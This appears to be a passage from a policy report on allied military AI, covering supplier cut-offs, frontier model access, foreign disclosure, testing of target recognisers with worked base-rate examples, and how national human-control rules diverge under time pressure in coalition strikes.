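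Suppliers other than the United States also keep such control. Gupta (2026) points out in *What Middle Powers Risk When AI Goes to War* that France withheld the source code for the radar, mission computer and electronic warfare suite of the Rafale fighters it sold to India. India needs French authorisation for any substantive change to the aircraft, including fitting its own weapons.

Access can also end during an operation. In 2022 Ukrainian sea drones heading for Russian ships lost their connection because Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, had decided not to activate the Starlink satellite service near Crimea. In March 2025 Washington temporarily suspended intelligence and military assistance to Ukraine. Nearly four years after the Crimea incident, the imaging company Planet Labs restricted access to its images of Iran and the surrounding conflict zone at the White House's request. Ukraine and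 Planet's customers had little say in these decisions.

Gupta also warns of a "soft kill switch", in which a supplier slows a system down, reduces its accuracy or replaces its best version with an older one. She cites no case of this happening to an ally. A ministry can prepare by running the same test images every month and recording the accuracy and response time, since a deliberate slowdown and an ordinary software fault would both show up in the results. An ally's data can also be exposed, because the US CLOUD Act lets American authorities order American companies to hand over data they store in other countries, such as on a server in Warsaw or Canberra.

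Decision support software like NATO's Maven would probably be much less useful after a few months without updates, even if Palantir is right that nobody can switch Maven off.

### Access to frontier models

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models, and nearly all of those open to NATO members come from American companies. Claude Mythos, made by Anthropic, interests defence ministries because it is unusually good at finding flaws in software. *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the model found vulnerabilities in classified US systems within hours during a government test. At first, only a few countries, including the United Kingdom, could evaluate it, while EU institutions openly demanded access.

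In June 2026 a US export-control directive required Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) reports that Anthropic couldn't verify its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone until Washington lifted the controls. By the Ankara summit in July, the US government had turned to giving allies wider access through a programme called Project Glasswing. Stanciuc writes that Washington "whipsawed" between the two policies.

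Access is easier now. Anthropic released new versions of both models on 9 November. According to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, Fable is generally available, and organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos. NATO's core institutions also have OpenAI's advanced cyber models. But both companies are American, and the US government, which imposed the June controls, could impose new ones.

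A country that builds its own command system to avoid dependence is still dependent if that system sends queries to an American model on American servers. The system can lose some of its abilities overnight, even if the national software has no faults. Brookings suggests keeping open-weight models as a fallback. Their developers publish the trained parameters, so a ministry can download them and run them on its own computers. Such a model may perform worse, but nobody abroad can withdraw an installed copy. The national software has to be able to switch models, and engineers need to test the switch before they rely on it.

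### The backlash against Palantir

CSET says the newer obstacles to shared decision support include political backlash over deals with American vendors and doubts about those vendors' reliability after Washington's dispute with Anthropic. Palantir has attracted much of the backlash, including marches in Poland and the Dutch parliament's call for a European alternative.

Admiral Pierre Vandier, who heads Allied Command Transformation, told Politico in May 2026 that Europe had no viable alternative to Palantir's battlefield AI, according to The European Conservative's *Europe Has No Rival to Palantir's War AI, NATO Says*. Europe probably has no single product with Maven's breadth, but it is less clear that every army needs one. Three Danish firms had systems similar enough to compete for Denmark's contract, though the forces then cancelled the tender. A brigade that only needs to share positions,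 tracks and orders can manage with much less than Maven.

Ministries worried about Washington may overlook the risk that the backlash will lead their own voters or parliament to turn against the supplier, which can also cost a government access to a system. The effect on the brigade that relies on the system is the same either way, so the contract needs an exit plan. The plan should let the ministry export its data in an open format and keep using the software long enough to train staff on a replacement.

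### Foreign disclosure, the everyday obstacle

Sudden cut-offs are rare. Allied data is more likely to be delayed by foreign disclosure, the procedure a country uses to decide which classified information an ally may see.

Suppose an American analyst finds a missile launcher in a satellite picture. The picture is secret because its sharpness would reveal how good the satellite is. Before an ally can see it, a disclosure officer checks the rules for that source and that ally and approves a blurred copy or only the coordinates. By the time someone transfers the approved version to a network the ally can read, the launcher may have moved.

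CSET examines how decision support systems could help a coalition build a common operating picture, make joint decisions about targets, speed up foreign disclosure, and translate between languages. Maven already provides some of these services in some US commands. In the worst cases, language barriers have contributed to near-fatal incidents in the field.

Disclosure is the use that would help the other three most, since a shared picture needs data that allies have permission to see. A hypothetical headquarters that reviews 400 items a day, at three minutes each, needs 20 hours of officers' time. If software drafts the decision for 300 routine items and an officer confirms each in 20 seconds, the total falls to under seven hours. The saving depends on the officer trusting the drafts, and an officer who spends 20 seconds on an item will miss some of the software's mistakes. If the software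 wrongly holds something back, an ally acts without it and may never find out, but nobody can take back a secret released by mistake. A sensible rule would let the software recommend release and leave the decision to a person.

Software can apply a disclosure rule faster, but it cannot change a rule that is too strict. CSET concludes that the main obstacles to using these systems in coalitions are political or bureaucratic, and NATO officials agree. Breaking Defense (2026) reports that Major General Paul Lynch, NATO's deputy assistant secretary general for intelligence, told a Colorado conference in May 2026 that intelligence had to reach commanders across "32 national classification systems". He said that commercial data, such as private satellite images, mostly enters NATO through "exceptions and workarounds". According to Defense News (2026), he asked for new data-use policies, classification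 guides, contract frameworks and rules on what allies may release, which he called "unglamorous work".

Vandier made a similar complaint in November 2026, telling the newsletter Rapporteur that outdated security policies hold back NATO's use of AI by limiting what classified information allies can share. Sputnik's *NATO's Military AI Hindered by Outdated Security Rules* (2026) relayed his words. Sputnik is a Russian state agency with an interest in making NATO look divided, but the complaint fits what Lynch said in May. It also fits what Vandier told Euronews (2025) in February of that year, that members needed confidence in the data they use and a common understanding of the rules.

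Some rules restricting data sharing exist for good reasons, and the United States isn't the only country reluctant to share. After an intelligence leak from the US administration in 2025, Chatham House's *For NATO's collective defence, Europe must lead on data sharing* (2025) noted European concern about how NATO's strongest member handles sensitive military data. A government that loosens its rules has to be confident that every recipient will protect the data.

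All four connections require decisions about what to disclose, but at different points. With a common system, someone has to label each item before loading it. A gateway can apply a fixed rule to every message, which is fast but allows no exceptions. With liaison officers, someone must decide what they may see when they arrive, and the officers must then judge each day what to repeat. A ministry that buys the common system but has nobody to label its data will either withhold most of it or load it without protection.

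### Sovereign AI and joint operations

Many governments have responded to these risks by seeking sovereign AI, which a country can run, change and keep using without another country's permission. ICDS's *Europeanising NATO* (2026) argues that European allies need to be able to use military AI, including advanced models, without the United States. ECFR and CSET both want allies to share data more easily, but they disagree about who should control the software.

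ECFR accepts that NATO needs common command systems and a common architecture for drones. ECFR wants every participating government to be able to read the source code, and an independent multinational authority to certify, manage and distribute it. Its model is the open-source operating system Linux, which many companies use and adapt but no single firm controls. If Washington refuses, it thinks the EU, Canada, Norway, the UK and Ukraine should build their own architecture, even at high cost.

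The proposal would solve the problem with GRA, because no single air force would decide which parts of the code others may see. It would also let a government repair its own copy if the authority stopped working. But the comparison with Linux is weaker than ECFR suggests. A network of maintainers, many of whom work for competing companies, decides what enters the Linux core, and the foundation that ECFR credits with this mainly provides money and services. In October 2024 the project removed around a dozen Russian maintainers to comply with sanctions, although its code stayed open. An alliance authority could face similar restrictions, depending on where it is legally based and whether it uses any component controlled under ITAR.

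Inspectors also learn less from the code of an AI system than from the code of ordinary software. A target recognition model's behaviour depends on millions or billions of numbers set during training, so inspectors would need the trained model, a description of its data, and its test results, as well as the program that runs it. Giving all of this to 32 governments makes a leak to Russia more likely. Governments could reduce that risk by letting inspectors read the material only in secure rooms, but this would make independent repair harder.

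The cost of a European alternative depends on how much of the technology must be sovereign. Chatham House thinks that fully sovereign European infrastructure would take years, perhaps decades, and be hugely expensive. Brookings expects five American companies to spend more than $700 billion on capital projects in 2026, much of it for AI, while the European Commission's current tender for AI computing centres offers up to €10 billion of public money. A shared architecture for exchanging sensor data would be a much smaller project, and Ukrainian volunteers started Delta with far less money.

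CSET warns that pursuing sovereign AI may complicate future allied operations. RUSI's *Ukraine-NATO training and analysis team gets classified, AI-enabled Google Cloud* (2025) gives this some support, reporting that NATO members disagree about what a "sovereign" cloud is, which delays purchases and makes interoperability harder. The German Marshall Fund's *Guidelines for Advancing Transatlantic Defense Tech Collaboration* (2026) adds that conflicting rules on military AI, together with pressure for sovereignty, could split American and European technology into silos. GLOBSEC, a Slovak think tank, is more worried about "unmanaged decoupling" between NATO and the EU than about differences between their approaches.

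These warnings apply to national systems that cannot exchange data, but a country can own its system and still share data with allies. Ukraine owns Delta, for example, which follows NATO standards. A common system can also fail to produce a common picture if its members withhold data. CSET's warning therefore applies most strongly to a ministry that insists on its own formats, clouds and security rules, and much less to one that owns its software but adopts the alliance's data labels and formats.

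The German Marshall Fund advises governments to distinguish between political, industrial, data, operational and procurement sovereignty, and to decide which of these they must fully protect. These distinctions help a government choose how to connect. A ministry that cares most about data could run an American product on its own servers and have its own people control access. If it cares most about jobs and industry, it needs a domestic supplier, even if the supplier's product is weaker. If it most wants to be able to keep fighting when an ally objects, it needs software, data and export rights that do not depend on that ally, and the common system is the worst of the four choices.

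Almost no ally can be completely independent in AI. Noetra, Japan's project to build its own AI models for robots and industry, plans to use about 27,500 processors from the American company Nvidia, so even a model that Japan trains and owns would depend on American chips. Brookings therefore recommends "modular sovereignty", in which countries protect their freedom of choice at the most important layers and accept dependence at the others. For a defence ministry, the layers to protect first are the ones an ally or a supplier could withdraw during a war, such as a hosted model, a data feed or the right to use mission-planning software.

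A ministry can find these layers by disconnecting them. During a national exercise, it could cut the brigade's link to the ally's system for a day, then separately cut the link to the supplier's servers. Staff would record which tasks stop, how out of date the map becomes, and how long liaison officers need to restore a usable picture. If artillery missions stop when the link goes down, the ministry should pay for a fallback before it pays for new features.

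## Testing a system that several countries will rely on

An army that runs an ally's model, or acts on an ally's detections, also takes on the ally's errors. When an official asks whether anyone has checked for them, the usual answer is that the system is "approved". Approval may mean that the system keeps secrets safe, that it works, or that using it is lawful, and different people decide each of these on different evidence.

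### Security, performance and law

Security accreditation covers who can get into a system and what could leak out of it. Performance testing measures how often the system is right and how it fails. A weapons review is a legal judgement. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires a state that acquires a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Britain, Australia and Japan are parties to the protocol. The United States is not, but the Pentagon reviews new weapons under its own policy.

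Britain spreads these decisions across several offices. Its main rules for military AI are in JSP 936, the Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024).

| Approval | Who decides in Britain | What an ally usually sees |
|---|---|---|
| Security | The project, which must keep showing that the system is secure | The level of secret the system may handle, but not its known weaknesses |
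| Performance | The official who owns the risk, on the testers' evidence | Whatever Britain chooses to hand over |
| Weapons review | Military lawyers | Often only that a review took place |

A project with severe or critical ethical risk also needs approval from the ministry's second most senior civil servant or, in exceptional cases, from ministers.

None of these approvals can replace another. NATO's Maven has full security approval, but a brigade can't infer its false alarm rate from that. A weapons review needs performance evidence, because a lawyer can't judge whether a weapon can distinguish soldiers from civilians without knowing its error rates in the expected conditions. But the lawyer's conclusion may not apply to an ally. Britain has given up cluster munitions by treaty and the United States has not, so a cluster munition could pass an American review and fail a British one. Software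 that only ranks targets for a commander might get no review, since lawyers disagree about whether it counts as a weapon or a means of warfare.

### Why an ally's good result may not carry over

The most impressive number in a trial report often depends on how many real targets the organisers included. Performance results can therefore be hard to share, although they look easier to share than legal opinions because they are numbers.

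A hypothetical recogniser finds 90 per cent of missile launchers and wrongly flags 1 per cent of other vehicles. The country that built it runs a trial, and an ally then uses it to watch a border.

| | Trial | Border |
|---|---|---|
| Launchers | 500 | 50 |
| Other vehicles | 500 | 9,950 |
| Launchers flagged | 450 | 45 |
| Other vehicles flagged | 5 | about 100 |
| Share of alerts that are right | 99% | 31% |

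The software is the same in both columns, but when launchers fall from one vehicle in two to one in 200, false alerts outnumber correct ones, even though the software rarely mistakes an ordinary lorry for a launcher. Statisticians call the share of vehicles that are real targets the base rate. If the base rate is p, the share of alerts that are correct is 0.9p / (0.9p + 0.01(1 − p)). Any ally can put its own base rate into this formula.

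Overall accuracy, which suppliers like to quote, instead rises from 94.5 per cent in the trial to 99 per cent on the border, because nearly all the vehicles there are ordinary ones that the software correctly ignores. A program that never flagged anything would score 99.5 per cent on the border.

For nine in ten alerts on the border to be right, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.05 per cent, a twentieth of the trial's figure. A tester who sees no false alarms in 6,000 ordinary vehicles can be about 95 per cent confident that the true rate is below 0.05 per cent. The trial had only 500 ordinary vehicles, and its five false alarms are consistent with a true rate from 0.3 to 2.3 per cent. On the border, 60 per cent of alerts would be right at the lower rate and 16 per cent at the higher.

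The organisers had a good reason to fill the trial with launchers, because a trial with only 50 would have given a poor estimate of how often the software misses them. JSP 936 similarly allows teams to over-represent rare objects in a model's data so that it learns to recognise them. It also requires teams to state how the training and test data are distributed, and an ally needs that information to correct the result.

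The error rates can change too. Snow, camouflage, a cheaper camera or an unfamiliar make of lorry may cause more errors in software that worked well in a desert. If the recogniser found only 70 per cent of launchers on the border and flagged 3 per cent of other vehicles, about one alert in ten would be right.

### What allies need to give each other

It follows that an ally who receives only "99 per cent" can't use it. It needs:

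- the test conditions, including the number of targets and other vehicles, the terrain, the weather and the sensor;
- the rates of misses and false alarms, separately for each setting;
- the origin of the training and test data;
- the exact version of the model that the testers used;
- notice of any retraining before the new version reaches a shared network.

Suppliers to the British defence ministry will already have some of this on file. According to the law firm Burges Salmon, the Defence AI Centre's handbook for industry requests model cards, which are short documents describing a model's purpose and limits, along with data cards and system cards. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) proposes that evidence for the American defence department be collected under explicit claims about a system, from the origin of its training data to its cybersecurity test reports.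 Allies could exchange files of either kind without agreeing on a common pass mark.

The file should cover the whole system, including the image recogniser. *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* (Cole and Wilkinson, 2026) describes an allegation that an American strike on a school in Iran relied on out-of-date data after an algorithm had reportedly identified the target. Testing image recognition on new pictures would not reveal that the system's database was out of date.

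### When the model changes after the test

A test result applies only to the version of the model that was tested, and the AUKUS partners have already retrained models in flight and exchanged them between aircraft. Retraining can raise a model's average score while making it worse for one of the allies.

A test set might contain 900 pictures of launcher A and 100 of launcher B. The old version of a model finds 90 per cent of each, or 900 in all. Engineers retrain it on pictures of A under new camouflage, and it now finds 95 per cent of A but only 60 per cent of B. The total rises to 915. The country that faces A has a better model, but an ally that faces B now misses four launchers in ten instead of one. If the engineers report only the total, the update will look like an improvement to the ally.

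JSP 936 requires British teams to test an updated model's old behaviour as well as its new behaviour, partly to catch this kind of forgetting. During a mission there may be no time for a full test. A crew could at least test the model on a stored set of pictures that covers every ally's priority targets, and go back to the old version if any score drops too far.

Models can also get worse without any update when the enemy changes its equipment and tactics. CSIS's *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* warns that a system that tested well can fail six months into operational use. It adds that the British duty to monitor performance has not yet been turned into concrete contract terms.

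Moving a model to another country's aircraft also causes problems because the camera and processor are different. JSP 936 requires teams to analyse such differences when they transfer AI from one operational system to another, but secrecy can make that hard. JSP 936 also requires a model trained on classified data to be classified at least as highly as the data, so an ally that isn't cleared to see the images may not be allowed to have the model either. That ally might still receive the model's detections but be unable to test the model itself.

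### Two allies, two answers

Paul Lynch, the NATO intelligence official who called for clearer rules on releasing data, also asked his audience in that May 2026 speech to imagine two members, each with a national AI model trained on its own imagery and labelled in its own way. The two members send the same NATO commander reports that contradict each other. Breaking Defense quotes Lynch asking which report the commander should use, "on what basis, with what confidence?" He said NATO needs agreed standards for how members train and document models, how they mark AI products with their origin, and what level of confidence is good enough in each setting. He thought the next three years would decide whether those standards came before the technology outran them.

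Lynch's scenario was hypothetical, and he gave no count of real contradictions, but the border example shows why his question about origins matters. Suppose two allies check the same 10,000 vehicles with separately built recognisers, each with the original error rates, whose mistakes are unrelated. When both flag a vehicle, it is a launcher 98 per cent of the time. When only one does, it is a launcher about 4 per cent of the time. A contradiction is therefore useful, provided the commander knows that the models are independent and how accurate each one is.

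If both allies run the same model on the same pictures, their reports will always agree, so the second report adds no evidence. A vehicle that both flag is still a launcher only 31 per cent of the time. The two copies also miss the same launchers, one in ten of the total, whereas two independent models would both miss only about one in 100.

Real models fall between these extremes, because separate companies often start from the same public models or buy pictures from the same satellite firms. A headquarters that wants to check one ally's report against another's therefore has to know where both models' data came from. An alliance that standardises on one product should keep at least one different recogniser in use to check it, even a slightly worse one.

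### What exists so far

JSP 936, the British Ministry of Defence's policy on AI, is unusually explicit about allied AI. The published edition is version 1.1, from November 2024, and the ministry promised to review it at least every two years, which made a review due by November 2026. Before British forces use a model from another country, the responsible senior officer *must* be satisfied that it meets British policy, and a statement of ethical assurance has to support this. When Britain shares its own AI with partners, the officer *should* be satisfied, as far as possible, that they will use it in line with the policy. The ministry uses "must" for compulsory steps and "should" for recommended ones, so the rule is stricter for AI that Britain receives than for AI it shares.

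The ministry also requires the same level of confidence in AI from outside suppliers as in its own, and accepts that teams may have to arrange extra testing when a supplier's evidence falls short. But its cover note describes much of the document as an "aiming point or ideal end state", because many of the supporting tools were still in development. Part 2, which contains the detailed guidance, is not public. Allies can read what British teams ought to do but can't easily tell how much of it they have done, so Cole and Wilkinson's call for mandatory testing and more openness about implementation matters outside Britain too.

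Britain's AI Model Arena, a facility for testing models, went live in March 2026, according to Hogan Lovells' *AI in defence*. Government Transformation's *MoD launches AI Model Arena to speed up defence procurement* reports that it can score up to 100 models at a time for performance, reliability, robustness and security. The tender site Stotles lists a £2.5 million competition, which closed in September, for models that detect military objects. Entries were to be judged on how the models performed rather than on written proposals alone. The Arena could in principle test an ally's model on British pictures.

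**AUKUS.** The "test and reference environment" planned for 2026 is meant for simulating operations, but the Royal Navy named no site, owner or opening date when it announced the plan in February. Running everyone's software through the same simulated scenarios would make the results much easier to compare, because any difference in the scores would come from the software. However, JSP 936 cautions that AI can pick up on different features from those a person notices, so a simulation that looks realistic to people may still mislead a model. The partners would also need to hold some scenarios back, because if suppliers see the same ones year after year, their models will improve on those scenarios without necessarily performing better at sea.

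NATO's start-up accelerator, DIANA, has well over a hundred affiliated test centres, mostly national laboratories, universities and companies. Young firms use them to develop products, but the centres do not certify for all members that a recogniser is accurate enough to use. NATO's annual interoperability exercise in Poland mainly checks whether systems can exchange data, which does not show that their detections are correct. NATO's technical staff know the problem. Eva Vandersmissen, a data scientist at NCIA, gave a talk at a geospatial intelligence conference entitled "Breaking the Demo Illusion", on the gap between perfect AI demonstrations and operational reality.

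Routine testing agreements may be the most useful arrangements. In *Military AI Cooperation Toolbox*, Stanley-Lockman (2021) counted 11 allies and partners with bilateral test and evaluation agreements with the United States, among them Britain, Australia, France and Germany. These agreements let each country use the other's test ranges for a fee and legally share test data. Canada and New Zealand are covered by a five-nation programme with Australia, Britain and the United States. Japan had no such agreement in 2021, and would have needed a new one to pay for tests at American sites or exchange test data on the same terms. Japan now requires tests before use and after each update, so it has more reason to seek an agreement.

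### Accepting, sharing or repeating a test

| Approach | Cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual recognition: members accept each other's tests | Lowest, since one test serves everyone | All members inherit one tester's conditions and mistakes |
| Joint testing | Shared, but partners have to agree on money, sites and data | The conditions are a compromise, and the partners see each other's faults |
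| Repeat testing by each user | Highest, and it recurs with every update | Small states may lack the testers and the pictures |

The cost of testing pushes governments towards mutual recognition. If a supplier updates its model every month and all 32 NATO members test each update, they will run 384 tests a year instead of the 12 needed under mutual recognition. Qualified testers are also scarce. *Growing the UK's AI Assurance Market in Defence and Security* (Knack, Shute and Ashurst, 2026) found that several factors limit both the supply of and demand for AI assurance services, even in Britain.

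Aviation authorities routinely build on each other's approvals to avoid duplicating work, but the Boeing 737 MAX shows the risk of accepting a certificate on trust. Other authorities relied on the American regulator, which had left much of the checking to Boeing. After two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people, the European regulator carried out its own review before letting the aircraft fly again. The same failure could happen with AI and be harder to notice, because a certificate issued for last year's version can still look valid after the system has been retrained.

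Joint testing suits a product that allies are still developing, since they can still change the design to fix the faults they find. Stanley-Lockman argues that testing a system in an unfamiliar environment also makes it more reliable and gives allies more reason to trust it, but adds that efforts to pool money for joint sites soon meet political obstacles. Paying to use an existing site is quicker. Britain and Ukraine have chosen closer cooperation, agreeing in their *Joint Declaration of Intent* of August 2026 to develop and test military AI together, include assurance in their joint research, and extend the results to trusted allies by mutual agreement. Tests on Ukrainian battlefield data would be more demanding than most peacetime trials, although they would represent only the conditions of Ukraine's battlefield.

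A smaller ally can get most of the benefit of repeat testing for much less than the full cost. It can accept its partner's results on matters that don't depend on place, such as whether the software runs reliably, and test error rates on its own territory. About 100 pictures of launchers in local conditions are enough to detect a serious fall in the share that the recogniser finds. If the true share is 90 per cent, the recogniser should find 90 of them, give or take six, so finding only 70 would clearly indicate a problem. Measuring the false-alarm rate requires thousands of pictures of ordinary vehicles, but these are cheap to collect because a country can photograph its own roads.

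Testing a shared system takes at least a few people who can run the test and dispute the result. Goussac and Boulanin conclude that governments' legal obligations and policy commitments require them to keep an independent capacity to test suppliers' claims. They also want governments to publish what they expect of suppliers, including acceptable error rates and test protocols. If allies published compatible expectations for one use at a time, starting with something like vehicle recognition, a supplier could run one set of tests and several governments could read the results. That would supply part of the baseline AI standard for specific military uses that the German Marshall Fund considers necessary for interoperable systems.

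### When the results stay secret

None of these approaches works if the country that ran the trial won't release the results. Stanley-Lockman expects allies to hesitate to share test data that reveals their systems' vulnerabilities. Their hesitation would be reasonable, because an enemy could use a table of miss rates by terrain and weather to decide where to place its launchers.

Allies can limit what they share in several ways. The owner of the test can report whether the system passed an agreed threshold in each setting without giving the exact rate. A country with secret pictures can run an ally's model on them at home and send back only the scores, although the ally then has to hand over the model. Where both the model and the pictures are too sensitive to send, the two countries' testers can work in one secure room. As a last resort, the receiving headquarters can mark an untested feed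 as untested on the map and require a second source before acting on it.

Contracts sometimes stop allies from sharing test results. JSP 936 advises British teams buying AI to settle who owns the data, algorithms, models and tests, and Stanley-Lockman found that most American defence contracts leave data rights with the contractor. A ministry that doesn't secure the right to show test results to named allies may need the supplier's permission to warn them about a fault.

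## Agreeing who decides to use force

Allies can agree on how accurate a system is and still disagree about who must look at a target before someone fires. Each government has its own rule on human control, which sets out what a person must know, decide and be able to stop when a system helps to select or attack a target. The rules sound alike because most of them require "appropriate" human judgement, control or involvement, but they can lead to different decisions about the same attack.

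### What the words require

Suppose a commander launches a drone to circle over a ten-kilometre square for an hour and attack any enemy radar that switches on. If the rule requires human judgement over the use of force, the commander may have satisfied it by choosing the area, the hour and the type of target. If it requires human control over each attack, an operator has to check every radar before the drone attacks it. If it requires only the power to stop the system, the drone can attack without approval as long as an operator can call it off. If jamming cuts the radio link, the drone can carry on under the judgement rule, but it has to hold fire if each attack needs confirmation, and it should probably return if someone must always be able to stop it.

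The United States is closest to the judgement rule. The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Officials often take this to mean that a person must approve each attack, but Horowitz (2025) points out in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* that US policy contains no such requirement. The directive does include some power to stop a weapon. It requires clear procedures for operators to switch functions off, and a weapon that can't finish an attack within the intended time and area must break off or ask for more input.

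Most new autonomous weapons, but not semi-autonomous ones, also need approval from three senior officials before development and again before use. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, the difference is whether an operator selected the target. The directive does not apply to software that isn't itself a weapon. An officer could therefore take only seconds to accept a target nominated by Maven and fire a guided missile at it, and the Pentagon might have fully complied with the directive without anyone examining how Maven produced the suggestion.

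On 5 June 2026 a presidential memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and ordered yearly reviews after that, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. The deadline passed in early September, and no new version appears to be public. Small Wars Journal (2026) reports that the update must ensure that autonomous weapons respect the chain of command and operational authorities. This differs from requiring human judgement, because a weapon can operate within its commander's orders while nobody looks at the targets.

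Allies have an interest in how the directive is rewritten. Senator Ruben Gallego's office published a letter asking how a rapid rewrite would protect allied militaries and civilians in host countries. According to Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026), the Pentagon's January AI strategy appears to drop the human-judgement requirement, although the directive still contained it. A Senate committee has approved a draft defence bill that would write the requirement's wording into law, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. For now, an allied official should work from the 2023 text and ask American colleagues what is in the draft rewrite.

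The human control Britain requires over a weapon depends on the situation. The UK Ministry of Defence's *JSP 936 Part 1* calls for "meaningful human control" exercised through "context-appropriate human involvement", and the ministry considers it impossible to list in advance which kinds of system are acceptable. *New UK government position on autonomous weapons*, by the campaign group Article 36, objects that the phrase "could mean almost anything". A parliamentary question in September 2022, recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Autonomous Weapons* (2022), asked what guidance officers would get on applying it. The ministry's position is partly reasonable, because a ship's gun shooting down missiles and a drone hunting vehicles in a town need different supervision. But an ally can't tell from the phrase what human involvement a British officer will insist on.

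France and Germany have mainly said which autonomous weapons they reject. In 2021 the French defence ministry's ethics committee ruled out lethal weapons that can change their own rules for engaging targets and act without any assessment by the command. It conditionally accepted weapons with some autonomy. Germany's governing parties rejected lethal weapons wholly outside human control in their coalition agreement of the same year. Very few real weapons would fall under either ban, so neither position settles how long a French or German officer must spend on a target that software has suggested.

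The European Union has a more specific rule, but it applies only to EU funding. According to *AI in Defence in Europe* (2026), by the international law firm CMS, the European Defence Fund won't pay for systems that lack meaningful human control over selection and engagement decisions in strikes against individuals. This comes close to requiring human control over each attack. A member state can still buy or use a weapon without such control with its own funds.

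The Australian Department of Defence's *Policy Settings for Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (2026) makes an identifiable "Accountable Officer" responsible for each system and for choosing its control model. The models range from direct supervision by a person to machines working with other machines. The department's examples of Accountable Officers are capability managers, capability sponsors and design authorities, so the official who chose the control model may be far from the commander who has to approve a strike.

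| Country | Published position | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Weapons must allow "appropriate" human judgement, and operators must be able to deactivate them | Whether a person looks at each target |
| United Kingdom | Meaningful human control, through involvement that suits the context | How much involvement each context needs |
| France | No lethal weapon that can rewrite its own engagement rules outside the command | How closely to supervise weapons short of that |
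| Germany | No lethal weapon wholly outside human control | How much control is enough |
| Australia | A named official is accountable and chooses the control model | Which model suits targeting |
| Japan | People set a system's limits, monitor it and can step in | How long an operator gets to check a target |

The Cove calls the American, British and NATO formulas "siblings" because they all rest on the same law of war, which requires commanders to distinguish military targets from civilians, avoid excessive civilian harm and take precautions. According to the article, the formulas differ in procedure, training and record-keeping, and Australia has not chosen between them in its published doctrine.

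### One target, from detection to strike

In a hypothetical operation, a German drone films a missile launcher parked beside a warehouse. The coalition's shared software identifies the launcher and nominates it as a target. An American officer accepts the nomination, lawyers review it, and a French aircraft flying from an Italian base carries out the attack.

| Step | Caveat or rule that may apply | Who is responsible |
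|---|---|---|
| Germany releases the video | Germany may forbid its use for targeting | The German officer who releases and labels it |
| Software nominates the launcher | The headquarters' confidence threshold may be lower than an ally would accept at home | The commander who put the software into use, and the staff who set the threshold |
| The American officer accepts | The US standard of appropriate judgement | That officer and the coalition commander |
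| Lawyers review the target | French and American lawyers may apply different law | The commander who acts on their advice |
| The French crew attacks | French rules of engagement | The French commander and the crew |
| The aircraft uses an Italian base | Italy may allow only certain missions | The Italian government, for its permission |

The German caveat could disappear at the second step because the label on the video covers only that file. If other software has already extracted the launcher's coordinates, they are separate data. Unless they inherit the label, the American officer sees a dot on a map with no sign that Germany objected.

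Allies can also disagree during the legal review. The United States regards some economic facilities that sustain an enemy's war effort as lawful targets, and most of its allies don't. If the warehouse holds oil for export, an American lawyer might approve striking both it and the launcher, while a French lawyer might approve only the launcher. Under a long-standing NATO procedure, a national officer known as the red card holder can withdraw their country's forces from a strike. But the coalition can then assign the target to another country's aircraft, so a French red card wouldn't necessarily prevent the attack.

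Germany and Italy can't treat the video and the runway as neutral services, either. Under international law, a state that knowingly helps another commit an unlawful act can share responsibility for it. If the warehouse turned out to be full of people, investigators in four countries would need to know which data and model version led to the nomination. *AI on the Frontline* (Kreps, 2025) recommends attaching the time, model version, threshold and supporting evidence to every AI-assisted recommendation. Without that record, each officer can truthfully claim to have relied on the previous officer.

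### How speed weakens a strict rule

The Cove describes a night-time strike in which an Australian commander has 90 seconds to act on a recommendation from an ally's model. The model gives a confidence of 0.94, and the legal officer has 30 seconds to advise. The commander asks, "Are we operating to their standard or ours?", but by then it is too late to work out an answer.

Another invented example shows how the ally's standard can prevail. Software nominates 80 targets an hour, and each country must review a target before its own aircraft may attack it. Four American reviewers take three minutes per target, so together they review all 80. The ally has two reviewers, whose rule requires a more thorough check that takes ten minutes per target, so they clear only 12 an hour, or 15 per cent. After four hours, they have a backlog of 272 targets, which would take them more than 22 hours to review.

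| The ally's choice | Time per target | Reviewers | Targets cleared per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep its review and its staff | 10 minutes | 2 | 12 |
| Shorten the review | 90 seconds | 2 | 80 |
| Hire more reviewers | 10 minutes | 14 | 80 |

If the ally does not change its review or its staffing, it leaves 85 per cent of the targets to others. Its pilots are idle, its contribution looks small, and the Americans decide most of the strikes after a less thorough review. If it shortens the review to 90 seconds, its officers spend half as long on each target as the Americans do, even though its rule was supposed to be stricter.

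Suppose one nomination in ten is wrong, and that reviewers catch 90 per cent of the mistakes when they spend ten minutes on each nomination, 70 per cent in three minutes and 50 per cent in 90 seconds. With 14 reviewers, the ally would let through 0.8 wrong targets an hour. If its two reviewers rushed through the whole queue, they would let through four. If they kept to ten minutes and left the rest to the Americans, the coalition would let through about 2.2, nearly all of them targets that the ally never reviewed. On these assumptions, keeping to ten minutes is safer than rushing, but it does not protect most of the people at risk.

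The text of the ally's rule is the same in every case. "Context-appropriate involvement" can be reduced to a 90-second review because a fast campaign is part of the context. Australia's requirement of "informed judgement and care" can be reduced in the same way. This can happen without an amendment that a parliament could reject, if a commander notices that allied aircraft are waiting for targets and asks the reviewers to hurry. The Cove reports that Australian commanders deployed with partners already work in practice to whatever standard the partner built into its targeting tool.

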